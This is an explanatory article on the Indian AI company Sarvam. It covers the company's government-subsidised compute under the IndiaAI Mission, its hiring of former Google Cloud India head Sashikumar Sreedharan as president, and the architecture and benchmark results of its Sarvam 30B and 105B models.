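# Sarvam's appointment of former Google Cloud India head Sashikumar Sreedharan as president

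## Sarvam and the Indian programme that backs it

On 9 November 2026 the Indian AI company Sarvam named Sashikumar Sreedharan, until then managing director of Google Cloud in India, as its President and Chief Business Officer and gave him a seat on its board. The next day Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) called the hire a sign of shifting priorities and asked whether Sarvam could become a global "full-stack" company, one that itself sells every layer of an AI service, from computing capacity to models and the applications built on them.

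Sarvam builds AI models for Indian languages and sells services based on them to companies and government bodies. Pratyush Kumar, its chief executive, and Vivek Raghavan founded it in Bengaluru in 2023. The name is Sanskrit for "all". According to Business Today's *Sarvam AI the startup building India’s first homegrown generative AI* (2025), Kumar earned his doctorate at ETH Zurich, worked at IBM Research and Microsoft Research, taught at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, and co-founded AI4Bharat, which builds open-source AI for Indian languages.

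Raghavan had the longer business career. He started two companies in electronic design and sold both to Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, where he then ran large business units. He came out of retirement to volunteer on Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID system, and became its biometric architect. Much of this comes from *Sarvam’s Mission to Build a UPI for AI* (2023), an admiring account by Peak XV, one of Sarvam's first investors.

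### Models, stacks and sovereignty

A model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text, speech or images to recognise patterns and produce new content. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, and the number of parameters is a rough measure of its size. The larger of the two language models that Sarvam launched in February 2026 has 105 billion. A language model processes and generates text in tokens, units of about a word or less, and suppliers usually charge per token. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both need GPUs, the chips that large models run on, and companies that own none rent them by the hour.

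A developer can keep a model on its own machines and offer customers an API, an interface through which their software sends requests and gets answers back. Or it can publish the model's parameters, which makes the model open-weight and lets anyone the licence allows run it on their own machines.

Sarvam has used the word "full-stack" since its launch, but the term now covers more. At first it meant everything from training custom models to a platform on which businesses could write and deploy applications, but not computing capacity. By February 2026, the Indian government's press office was including computing infrastructure among the layers of Sarvam's business, in Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). The company still described its product as full-stack when it announced Sreedharan's appointment, as Business Standard's *Sarvam names Google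 Cloud India head Sashikumar Sreedharan as President* (2026) reported. Adding infrastructure makes the ambition much more expensive, since data centres need far more capital than software does.

The word "sovereign" also comes up often in descriptions of Sarvam. Sovereign AI is AI that a country or its companies control, but the term is ambiguous because control can refer to the model, the data or the machines.

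When Sarvam won government backing in April 2025, Raghavan promised models built "from scratch", according to Lokmat Times' *Sarvam AI selected to build India’s 1st artificial intelligence foundational model*. The government's standard was less strict. Abhishek Singh, an official at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, had told applicants that they could build on existing open-source models if they could convince the experts, Outlook Business reported in *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*.

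Another test is where data is kept. Raghavan also said that Indian companies would be able to use AI "without sending their data beyond borders", which matters most to some customers. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, another investor in Sarvam, said in *The Sarvam Moment*, Business Today's March 2026 profile of the company, that rules in banking and finance often require local models, local storage and domestic hosting. A system can meet some of these requirements without meeting them all. A foreign open-weight model running in an Indian data centre, for example, keeps data in India but was not trained there. This case is central to later arguments about Sarvam.

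India is weakest in hardware. Raghavan told Business Today that the country was "not in that race today" in chips and would have to import them, though that could change in perhaps five years. Sarvam trained its models on chips from the US company Nvidia. BasisPoint Insight's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam’s Round* also counts Sarvam's shareholders as a foreign dependency, because they include US venture firms. The Press Information Bureau wrote that Sarvam had developed, deployed and governed everything entirely in India, which could be true of the models and data but not of the hardware.

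### How the IndiaAI Mission pays for computing

Sarvam trained its large models on GPUs that the Indian government at least partly paid for through the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved the programme in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees). Jain and Thakur, in a 2026 white paper for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, put the share for computing at 4,563.36 crore, or 44 per cent. The rest goes to model building, datasets, applications, AI skills training, startup funding and safety.

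Sahdev (2026) reported in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the government spent only about 800 crore rupees of the 2,000 crore it had set aside for the previous year. He also disputes the emphasis on chips, because their price falls every year without public help while recordings and texts in India's smaller languages grow scarcer. His argument is persuasive about where additional money should go, but it is weaker for a company that needed thousands of GPUs in 2025 and could not wait for the price to fall. Sahdev grants that a startup cannot begin if it cannot afford a GPU.

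Private data-centre companies bid to supply the GPUs, most of which the government does not own. In the first round, 19 companies submitted proposals, ten passed the technical evaluation, and officials opened those ten companies' price offers on 22 January 2025, according to NeGD (2025), a government digital agency. The lowest bid for each type of chip, known as the L1 price, becomes the programme's price for it. The average over the first three rounds was about ₹115 per GPU-hour, and about ₹140 for Nvidia's H100, the chip Sarvam received, as Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported.

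The subsidy covers up to 40 per cent of that computing cost for eligible users, according to a minister's answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. Taking 40 per cent off ₹115 leaves ₹69, close to the subsidised rate of ₹65 an hour that Jain and Thakur give.

To get subsidised GPU hours, a startup, researcher or public body registers on an official portal and proves it is eligible. It then submits a proposal with its technical approach, expected impact and estimated bill. IndiaAI, the government body that runs the programme, automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU hours and sends larger ones to a committee, which publishes its decisions once a month. The user pays the supplier whatever the subsidy does not cover. The automatic limit suits a university laboratory or a small product team, but a cluster the size of the one Sarvam received would use up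 5,000 GPU hours in about 73 minutes.

The programme began by rationing scarce GPUs, but it has since changed its terms for suppliers because too few Indian users came forward. In October 2026 officials told Business Standard that in the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government would buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and hand it out as applications arrived. They also expected to encourage suppliers to sell capacity abroad at commercial rates.

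Companies that want to build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks, apply separately. The call for proposals opened on 30 January 2025 and had drawn 506 by the end of April, according to IndiaAI's *Building India’s Foundational AI Models*. An expert panel judged each proposal's team, approach, timetable, planned uses and financial prospects. The government chose four startups in the first phase and eight more organisations in September 2025. By August 2026 it had 20 proposals on its list.

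### What Sarvam received and what it owes

Sarvam was the first of the four to be selected. On 26 April 2025 the government chose it to build an open-source model of 120 billion parameters (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Yotta Data Services, an Indian data-centre company, provided 4,096 H100 GPUs for six months. The total cost was ₹246.71 crore, of which the subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, or 40 per cent, according to IndiaAI website figures in TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI*.

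The official figure for Sarvam's support, however, is ₹246.72 crore, which the Press Information Bureau described on 21 February 2026 as "financial and compute support". That is the whole bill, and the arithmetic supports this. Running 4,096 GPUs around the clock for six months takes about 18 million GPU hours, so the total works out to roughly ₹138 an hour, almost exactly the programme's price for an H100 before any subsidy.

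The most likely explanation is a change of policy. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that the government would bear the full computing cost of training foundation models and keep the 40 per cent rate for inference and applications. But earlier in February 2026, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) described support for model builders as up to 25 per cent of computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity, which matches neither of the other figures. The safest conclusion is that Sarvam received computing worth about ₹247 crore, with the split between grant and investment unclear.

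Sarvam's allocation was the largest at the time. BharatGen, a group of research institutions led by IIT Bombay, later received ₹989 crore, about four times as much.

In return, a selected company must meet milestones, because the government releases the money in stages, first as grants or computing credits and later in exchange for shares, according to IndiaAI's *Information webinar on call for proposals for India’s foundation AI models*. The company may sell what it builds and keeps the intellectual property, but Outlook Business reported that Singh told applicants the government would "retain full autonomy to use it for public good".

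Openness was a more contentious issue. Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify, asked why privately funded startups published their models while Sarvam's taxpayer-supported work stayed closed. Sarvam then said it would open-source its models, and Kumar replied that the state was getting equity in return for the computing it provided, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. The question of what the public can expect for its money came up again in a later dispute over subsidised GPUs.

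Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must turn into shares. In June 2026 Free Press Journal's *Centre may take 1-2% stake in AI startup Sarvam*, drawing on a report in the *Economic Times*, said they would probably become a stake of 1 to 2 per cent during a funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion. A stake of that size would be worth $15 million to $30 million. It would give the government a share in any commercial success but very little say over how Sarvam pursues it.

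### What Sarvam was aiming at before the hire

At its launch, Sarvam AI said it would train models for Indian languages and voice use, work with Indian companies on models built from their own data, and add AI to the country's digital public services. The founders had asked Peak XV what it would take to build "a UPI for AI", after the payments network that then carried 11 billion transactions a month. They had also asked how to deliver $10 worth of AI value to each of 500 million Indians by 2030, which would total $5 billion in value to users, not in sales.

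Government backing led Sarvam to put more emphasis on the model itself. In April 2025, Raghavan spoke of "critical national AI infrastructure". By June, after criticism of the state's support and of Sarvam's technical approach, the company and its investors were describing a plan to offer both models and applications, as large technology companies do, according to *Sarvam AI Charts Full-Stack Future With Model, Apps* (Das, 2025). Raghavan still defined success in civic terms. In a February 2026 interview, published by Outlook Business as *If we’re not ambitious, we’ll only build small things*, he said that Sarvam would have succeeded if every last citizen could easily get any service or product through a simple interface.

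The March 2026 profile in Business Today is the best baseline for judging any later shift. It reported that Sarvam measured its progress by technical capability rather than revenue or valuation, and quoted Kumar on "setting technical rather than financial goals". Kumar recalled that Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had invested in Sarvam, had told him that he spent most of his own time on technology. Kumar's main measure was the fraction of the knowledge needed for a globally competitive language model that Sarvam could develop in-house. An outsider would struggle to check that fraction, and it can rise even in a year when the company wins no customers. Only 30 to 40 people worked on the models, with a core of about 15.

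Sarvam did have a commercial plan in March. Raghavan expected the first substantial revenue to come from government work and from businesses with large field forces, such as insurers, banks, telecom companies and consumer goods makers, whose agents mostly deal with the public by voice and in local languages. Mohapatra estimated that Indian companies spent perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, or the low hundreds of millions at best, against a potential of tens of billions. He also warned that large companies would not choose Sarvam by default and that it would have to win technical trials against the global cloud providers, one of which then employed Sreedharan.

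Foreign markets were hardly a consideration in the programme. Jaspreet Bindra, founder of the advisory firm AI & Beyond, told Business Today that it was a mistake to dwell on whether anyone outside India would use the country's models, though he thought some developing countries might want frugal engineering at a low price.

Sarvam was therefore already selling to companies and governments by November 2026. A shift in its priorities would show in what it counts as progress, how it weighs sales against research, and whether it builds for buyers outside India. In June 2026, after the March profile, Sarvam raised $234 million, as CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026) reported. Investors who put in that much usually expect revenue, so any shift may have begun months before Sreedharan arrived.

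## The appointment of Sashikumar Sreedharan

Sarvam appointed Sreedharan President and Chief Business Officer, putting him in charge of almost every part of the company that deals with paying customers. He runs the business with companies and government bodies, and Sarvam expects him to win more work from developers, partner firms and "digital natives" (companies that began online). He also oversees marketing, finance, forward-deployed engineering, service delivery and commercial operations, Business Standard reported that day from a Press Trust of India dispatch.

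Sarvam presented the hire as a response to growth, with more than 100 customers already building on its products. It said that in its next phase it would deepen its research, develop products with global appeal and build an organisation that could work at a far greater scale. It repeated its view that companies should own their AI and keep data, models and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) in-house. Sreedharan said, "India should be a maker of the intelligence the world runs on." As reported, the announcement contained no sales target and no mention of any country outside India.

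### What he controls and what the founders keep

Forward-deployed engineering, probably the least familiar item on the list, places a supplier's engineers inside the customer's organisation until the system is in use. On its website, Sarvam promises customers a dedicated engineer from the first day. Its engineers design the agents with the customer's staff, connect them to existing software and stay until everything is live. Sarvam then keeps adjusting accuracy and cost, and provides support under a contract that commits it to a standard of service. In most companies, commercial operations covers the paperwork and planning behind sales, such as quotations, contract terms, renewals and forecasts.

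All this makes an AI contract expensive to start, and an invented example shows why it matters who is in charge. Suppose an insurer offers Sarvam ₹3 crore (30 million rupees) a year for a voice agent that reminds policyholders to renew. Sarvam would have to post four engineers there for nine months. At ₹0.6 crore a year each, they would cost ₹1.8 crore, and computing would cost another ₹0.9 crore, leaving Sarvam ₹0.3 crore in the first year. If the installation overran by three months, the engineers would cost a further ₹0.6 crore, and Sarvam would lose ₹0.3 crore on a contract that its sales staff would count as a success. In the second year, with the engineers gone, the same contract would leave ₹2.1 crore.

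When sales, delivery and finance have separate heads, the salesperson gets credit for signing the contract, the engineers get blamed if it overruns, and the accountants discover the loss at the end of the quarter. The chief executive has to settle any dispute between them. Sreedharan can settle it before anyone signs. He can charge separately for installation, reduce the scope, turn the customer away, or accept a loss in the first year in the hope of a profit in the second. He can also move engineers from a small customer to a large one, or insist that they reuse work done for one insurer when they build for the next.

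Finance departments normally keep salespeople's optimism in check, but a finance head who reports to the person responsible for sales has less freedom to challenge a generous forecast or an unprofitable deal. Sarvam's board will get its figures on whether contracts make money from the organisation that signed them. Auditors and outside directors can compensate for some of this, but they usually see the figures late.

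The functions Sarvam assigned to Sreedharan do not include research, product development, model training or computing infrastructure. Pratyush Kumar, as chief executive, led product development, research and overall strategy, according to Business Today's *Meet the minds behind Sarvam AI* (2026), a February profile of the founders. The announcement did not remove those responsibilities, so he presumably still decides what Sarvam builds. The effect on Vivek Raghavan is harder to judge, because his years on Aadhaar made him an obvious person to deal with government, and Sreedharan is now responsible for government business.

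In practice, the division of responsibilities will be less clean, because training models and serving customers require the same GPUs, and some engineers could work on either research or installations. The budget determines how many go to each. Sreedharan oversees the finance team that would normally draft it, and as a director he has a vote when the board approves it. He could therefore affect the pace of research considerably without managing any researchers.

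### From Wipro to Google Cloud

Sreedharan comes from Kerala and studied at the Government College of Engineering in Thiruvananthapuram, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala native Sashikumar Sreedharan to lead Google Cloud's India operations* (2025). He has worked in technology for more than thirty years, mostly for companies that sell software to businesses or install and run it for them. He began at Wipro, a large Indian IT services firm. Accounts of his career also mention IBM and the outsourcing company Sutherland Global Services, without dates.

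Two of his earlier jobs were in delivery, which helps to explain why Sarvam gave him that function along with sales. At SAP, the German maker of business software, he was responsible for delivering consulting services across India, China and Latin America. At CSC, an American IT services company, he headed Indian operations with 22,000 staff in six cities. Both details come from ACI Worldwide's *Sashikumar Sreedharan*, a conference speaker's biography from his time at Microsoft. Sarvam wants to operate at far greater scale, and he has run a very large organisation. But a services company like CSC grows mainly by adding people, which a company that sells access to models hopes to avoid.

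He has also joined a founder's company before. Happiest Minds, an Indian IT services firm whose executive chairman was Ashok Soota, appointed him chief executive and managing director. He had worked for 23 years by then, according to People Matters' *Sashi Kumar appointed CEO of Happiest Minds*. For 11 of those years he had headed profit centres, units whose managers are responsible for costs as well as sales. Soota expected Sreedharan's experience in global product and services companies to give the firm a "tremendous push", according to IT Voice's *Happiest Minds appoints Sashi Kumar as the new CEO*.

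The Microsoft biography lists over 27 years' experience, which dates it to roughly four years after that appointment, so he had left Happiest Minds within about four years. This is weak evidence of how his time at Sarvam will go, because he is joining below the rank of chief executive at a company its two founders still run.

He then returned to Microsoft, where he had worked before Happiest Minds. As a managing director of Microsoft India, he led its enterprise business, which sells to large organisations, for more than five years. In September 2023 he became chief operating officer for the Asia-Pacific region at Google Cloud, which rents out computing and software.

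On 1 July 2025 Google Cloud made Sreedharan managing director for India. He succeeded Bikram Singh Bedi, who took a regional post. Outlook Business' *Google Cloud Elevates Sashikumar Sreedharan as India MD Amid AI Push* described the job as leading the "go-to-market organisation", which sells to large companies and digital natives and looks after partners and developers. Sarvam has now given him responsibility for almost the same groups. He said at the time of the Google appointment that he was excited to "return to the field" after nearly two years in a regional operations job.

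Sreedharan held the India post for 15 months. On 7 October 2026, Karan Bajwa, Google Cloud's president for Asia Pacific, announced on LinkedIn that Sreedharan was leaving for "an external opportunity" and that Amit Kumar would take over as interim head. Kumar had run Google Cloud's business with digital-native companies in India, according to Rediff's *Amit Kumar Takes Helm As Google Cloud India MD Steps Down* (2026). Sarvam announced Sreedharan's appointment as president 33 days after Bajwa's post.

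There is little public evidence of how well he did in any of these jobs. Bajwa wrote that Google Cloud's momentum in India had "never been stronger", but such praise is common in farewells, and he gave no figures. Storyboard18's *Google India's ad engine grows in FY25 but net advertising revenue slips* reported that Google India's total revenue rose 3 per cent to ₹6,115.9 crore in the year to March 2025. But that year ended three months before he took over the India business, and the total includes advertising, which was not his responsibility.

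Outlook Business listed HDFC Bank, Flipkart, Apollo 24/7, Wipro and the government of Uttar Pradesh as Google Cloud customers in India when Sreedharan was starting his job there, so he inherited them. The ACI Worldwide biography credits him with moving Happiest Minds from traditional services to cloud and digital work, again without numbers. He has, however, dealt for years with the kinds of buyer Sarvam needs, and large companies have repeatedly appointed him to senior posts.

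### What he was selling at Google

In May 2026, a little over four months before he left, Sreedharan gave two interviews that show how he thought about the Indian market. In *Google intensifies cloud war, ties enterprise deals to its AI*, Das (2026) reported Sreedharan's view that Indian businesses were increasingly willing to sign long-term cloud contracts, as long as the offer started from what they could do with Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The model attracts the customer, and the long contract for computing and storage brings in steady income. This experience is directly useful to a full-stack supplier, which can try the same approach because it also sells both models and computing, although Google had far more computing to sell.

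Sreedharan could repeat at Sarvam much of what he said in the other interview, with the news agency ANI. He said that boards no longer asked what a language model could do and now wanted "a clear path to business value", through lower costs or new revenue. Banks and insurers were among the leaders, according to Asianet Newsable's *India well-positioned to be global AI leader* (2026). He mentioned customer care, incoming and outgoing calls, and the handling of health insurance claims, where software reads prescriptions and checks entitlements and a person takes over difficult cases. In March, Raghavan expected Sarvam's first substantial revenue to come from businesses that included banks and insurers.

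He also thought that startups and digital natives were adopting generative AI faster than older companies, because they had no ageing systems to work around. Sarvam has a reason to want more of them as customers, since with less old software to connect, each installation should take fewer months of a forward-deployed engineer's time. But they can also change supplier more easily, so income from them may be less secure.

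At Google, Sreedharan told companies not to move their data, because Google's software could index it on their own machines or in a rival's cloud. Sarvam makes a similar offer and will install its agents in a customer's private cloud, on the customer's own machines or on a network with no outside connection. But Google kept ownership of Gemini wherever the data was stored, while Sarvam argues that the customer should own the model as well. Sreedharan now has to persuade buyers that this difference is worth paying for, possibly including some to whom he recently sold Google's product.

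His optimism about Indian AI abroad also predates the move. While at Google, he told ANI that India would solve the problem of voice, video and local languages "better than anyone", and that the results would have global relevance. At the time, this was an argument for building on Google's platform. He seems to believe in the market, but he offered no evidence in either job that foreign customers want what India builds.

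### Has Sarvam changed its priorities?

Business Today saw a shift in Sarvam's priorities and wrote that the bigger test for the company would be "turning its research capabilities into a sustainable global business". The claim of a shift calls for some caution, because a company can begin to care more about sales without caring less about research.

The breadth of the job is the best evidence for a shift, since technology companies often hire experienced salespeople. Two weeks after Sarvam's announcement, Databricks, an American company that sells software for managing data and building AI, appointed Sandeep Cashyap to run its business with digital natives in India, according to Technuter's *Databricks Appoints Sandeep Cashyap as Senior Director for India's Digital Natives Business* (2026). Cashyap's job covers one group of customers in one country, the same group that Amit Kumar had looked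 after at Google Cloud. Even as head of Google Cloud in India, Sreedharan led a sales organisation for products that Google mostly designed elsewhere. At Sarvam he sits on the board of the company that makes the product, and finance reports to him. Sarvam would be unlikely to offer those terms if it regarded sales as a minor matter.

The founders' earlier remarks partly support the same conclusion. In March Kumar was still describing Sarvam's goals as technical rather than financial. A month earlier, Raghavan told Outlook Business that the milestone that would satisfy him was "not a financial milestone" and had been the same from the beginning. But the interviewer had asked about his personal satisfaction, and a founder who wants every citizen to have easy access to services may still need banks to pay for the computers.

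Sarvam had already been building a commercial side for months. On 31 July, IBM (2026) announced a collaboration with Sarvam aimed at government and regulated industries, and its photograph of the occasion included Shubham Arora, Sarvam's head of sales and business development. Sarvam had also taken on the consultancy YCP India as a partner to help companies move from small AI trials to organisation-wide use. In August, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) described a strategy of making localisation and deployment part of the product. Sreedharan is taking over work that other people began, and his appointment in November raised its rank within the company.

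Two other hires in 2026 are weaker evidence of a commercial turn. Rial Verma joined as general counsel from the software company Whatfix, where she had been head of legal, as Bar and Bench's *Rial Verma joins Sarvam AI as General Counsel* reported. In September Disha Sanghvi, who has a background in journalism, financial technology and marketing, became brand and communications lead, according to Free Press Journal's *Disha Sanghvi Joins Sarvam, Takes Charge Of Brand And Communications Strategy* (2026). Both appointments fit a commercial turn, since more customers mean more contracts to negotiate and more publicity to manage, but a company that had just raised so much money would probably have needed a lawyer and a spokesperson even if it had planned to spend the money on research.

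There is fairly good evidence that Sarvam is not retreating from research. It listed deeper research first among its plans in the announcement, although such a promise is easy to make. Hiring Devendra Chaplot was a stronger commitment. He joined in July from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and had previously held research jobs at Facebook's AI laboratory, the French developer Mistral AI and the American startup Thinking Machines Lab. He has won awards for work on embodied AI and autonomous navigation, which concern machines that act and find their way in physical surroundings. Sarvam would not have hired someone with that background to sell to insurers. Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam Unveils New AI Models, Hires Former xAI Researcher Devendra Chaplot* (2026) also lists frontier model research as a purpose of the June funding, along with more computing and stronger products for companies and government.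 Sarvam published another research release, Prism, less than a week before Sreedharan's appointment.

Business Today is therefore right about a shift in the sense that sales now has a leader with real power inside Sarvam. Research had not lost its place, though, since Sarvam was recruiting for both in the same half-year and had new money to pay for both. Choosing between them becomes difficult when money or GPUs run short, and it will then matter a great deal that the head of the business also runs finance.

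The word "global" is less well supported. Sreedharan has worked across Asia-Pacific at Google and on three markets at SAP, so he knows how to run a business outside India. Yet Sarvam defined his job by type of customer and has not publicly assigned him any foreign territory. Its only stated plan that bears on foreign buyers is to develop products with global appeal, and product development was Kumar's responsibility. Sreedharan can open an office in Dubai or Jakarta, but he needs Kumar's teams to build products that customers there would choose over Google's.

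## The models Sarvam has trained

Most of what Sreedharan has to sell depends on two language models from February 2026, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B. Samvaad, Sarvam's platform for voice and chat agents, runs on the 30B model, and Indus, its AI assistant, runs on the 105B model. The two models replaced Sarvam-M, which had about 24 billion parameters and was adapted from a Mistral AI model. Sarvam has also built models that transcribe speech, produce speech, read documents and make quick decisions.

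### Mixture of experts

Sarvam 105B is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model to process each token. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and 105B has 32. In an ordinary "dense" model, every layer applies all its parameters to every token. In 31 of 105B's layers, Sarvam split the largest block of parameters into 128 smaller networks, called experts. A router in each of these layers scores all 128 experts for each token. The eight with the highest scores process the token, along with a shared expert that processes every token. The layer combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer, where another router selects experts again. NVIDIA, whose engineers helped build the models, described this design in a technical post.

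About 10.3 billion of the 105 billion parameters are active for each token, according to *How to Deploy Sarvam 105b on NVIDIA GPUs*, a guide from the American cloud company Vultr. Each active parameter requires roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Sarvam 105B therefore needs about 21 billion operations per token, about 90 per cent fewer than the 210 billion a dense model of the same size would need. Eight experts out of 128 would be only 6 per cent, but the active share is nearer 10 per cent because the shared expert and the parts of each layer that relate tokens to one another run for every token.

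The model still needs enough memory to hold all 105 billion parameters, because the next token may go to any of the experts. At two bytes each, which is common for a newly trained model, the parameters take up 210 gigabytes, and Vultr's instructions spread them over eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. In November Sarvam released a compressed version that stores most parameters in about half a byte each. Kanchwala reported in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that this version takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on one Nvidia workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. That leaves about 31 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. A bank that wants to run the model on its own premises can start with a single card, though it would need more to serve many people at once.

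The 30B model works in the same way but uses six chosen experts per token. Sarvam AI's technical report, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, gives 2.4 billion active parameters. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, specifies that this figure leaves out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, so the active count is somewhat higher with them included.

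### Training, languages and licence

Sarvam trained the 105B model on 12 trillion tokens and the 30B model on 16 trillion. The text included code, web pages, specialist material, mathematics and writing in many languages, and Sarvam generated some of it artificially. Sarvam devoted a substantial part of the training to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. It then fine-tuned both models on worked examples and finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly.

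A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For the 105B model, that is 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion, or about 7.4 × 10²³ operations. The 30B model took about 2.3 × 10²³ by the same estimate, less than a third as much, even though it was trained on more text.

Sarvam's claim to have trained both models "from scratch" appears to be true in the sense that, unlike with Sarvam-M, it did not start from another developer's parameters. But Nvidia helped by lending engineers and supplying the software that Sarvam used for training.

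Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, the documentation for customers, lists ten Indian languages and English, and says the model accepts Indian languages in their own scripts, in Latin letters or mixed with English. The model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, covers all 22 "scheduled" languages, those listed in India's constitution. At the same price per token, an Odia sentence costs three times as much to process if the tokenizer splits each word into six tokens instead of two. Sarvam reported that its tokenizer needed fewer tokens per word in Indian languages than other open-source ones, with the largest savings in less common languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

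The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is 128,000 tokens for the 105B model. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gave 160,000 for the November version, but Sarvam's documentation for that version still lists 128,000, which is the limit that applies to API customers. For the 30B model, Outlook Business reported 32,000 tokens at launch, and later accounts give 65,000.

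Both models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. Any cloud company can therefore offer Sarvam 105B without paying Sarvam, so Sreedharan cannot charge much for access to the model alone. He has to earn money by running it more cheaply than others or by selling the engineering and applications around it.

### Sarvam's own comparisons

In its report, Sarvam compared 105B with three open-weight models of roughly similar size, all from 2025: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese developer Z.ai, gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI, and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba. These are some of the results; higher scores are better.

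| Benchmark | Task | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Academic knowledge | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Beyond AIME | Competition mathematics | 69.1 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| Arena Hard v2 | Difficult open-ended requests | 71.0 | 68.1 | 88.5 | 68.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
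| Tau2 | Multi-step tasks with tools | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of the 14 tests in the full comparison and lost only on software repair. Sarvam also compared it with larger models, but chose older ones, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and acknowledged that the newest models were built with much bigger budgets. On SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 68.1 to Sarvam 105B's 45.0. On BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for hard-to-find facts, Sarvam 105B scored 49.5 to o4-mini's 28.3.

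The report contains at least one slip. The text gives the 30B model's score on the AIME 25 mathematics test as 88.3, which is the larger model's score, while the accompanying table lists 80.0 for the 30B model.

Sarvam built its own test for Indian languages. Its staff wrote or collected 110 prompts in English, 50 of them general conversation and the rest science, mathematics and coding. Sarvam had each one translated into 22 languages and written in both the native script and Latin letters, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers from different models for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam supplied English reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to help it judge usefulness. Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of the comparisons on average, and the 30B model won 89 per cent.

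A lead that large is unlikely to be an accident of the scoring, and Sarvam published the prompts so that others could repeat the test. But the prompts were first written in English, so they are a weak test of whether a model understands a question that only someone in Odisha would ask. The scoring also rewards writing in the right script, which is useful to customers, but a rival could fix script errors more easily than poor reasoning. Nobody can be sure how well Gemini judges fluency in Santali, either.

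### Independent scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported much weaker results in *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* on 2 April 2026. The larger model scored 18 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. GLM-4.5-Air scored 23, Mistral Small 4 scored 27 and gpt-oss-120B scored 33. The 30B model scored 12, compared with 30 for GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model from Z.ai. Both Sarvam models scored higher than Sarvam-M, which had scored 8.

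GLM-4.5-Air lost to 105B on nearly all of Sarvam's tests but beat it on the independent index, largely because the tests were different. Sarvam's comparison did not include Terminal-Bench Hard, where a model has to complete programming jobs by typing commands. 105B scored 1.5 per cent on that test and GLM-4.5-Air scored 20.5 per cent. On Artificial Analysis's index of agentic tasks, however, 105B scored 25 and GLM-4.5-Air scored 21, which confirms one of Sarvam's strengths.

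Banks and insurers should worry most about the models' results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Sarvam 105B scored −60 and the 30B model −72. Both tended to guess when they should have declined to answer. In a conversation about an insurance policy, a confident but invented answer can do more damage than declining to answer.

These scores apply to the version from early 2026. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests behind its index, so the 18 from April isn't comparable with a score from November. In late November, its *Sarvam* page had no score for 105B on the new index. LLMBase's *Model Comparison*, which combines benchmarks from other sources, gave 105B a reasoning score of 32.2 in August, against 66.1 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its method is opaque, so these scores support only the general conclusion that 105B was then far behind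 a mid-priced Google model.

### The November version

On 22 November Sarvam replaced 105B with a new set of parameters, called Sarvam-105B-1711. On eight tests of conversational agents that Sarvam ran, the average rose from 42.6 for the February version to 73.9, according to 葉, and the score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1. Kanchwala reported a user's post on X that put the average for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 74.0 and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 66.3. Sarvam states in its notes on the model that the results come from internal testing, not from an outside audit or work in real banks and call centres.

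If those numbers are right, the February version trailed Flash-Lite by more than 31 points on the tasks that Sarvam most wants to sell. The old Indian-language score is even more surprising, because the same version had won 90 per cent of comparisons on Sarvam's earlier language test. Apparently a model can write pleasing answers in Tamil and still be poor at following instructions in it. The new version has improved so much that most of the earlier results are no longer a useful guide for buyers, but the documentation still lists the old mathematics scores and the 90 per cent win rate beside the new version's name.

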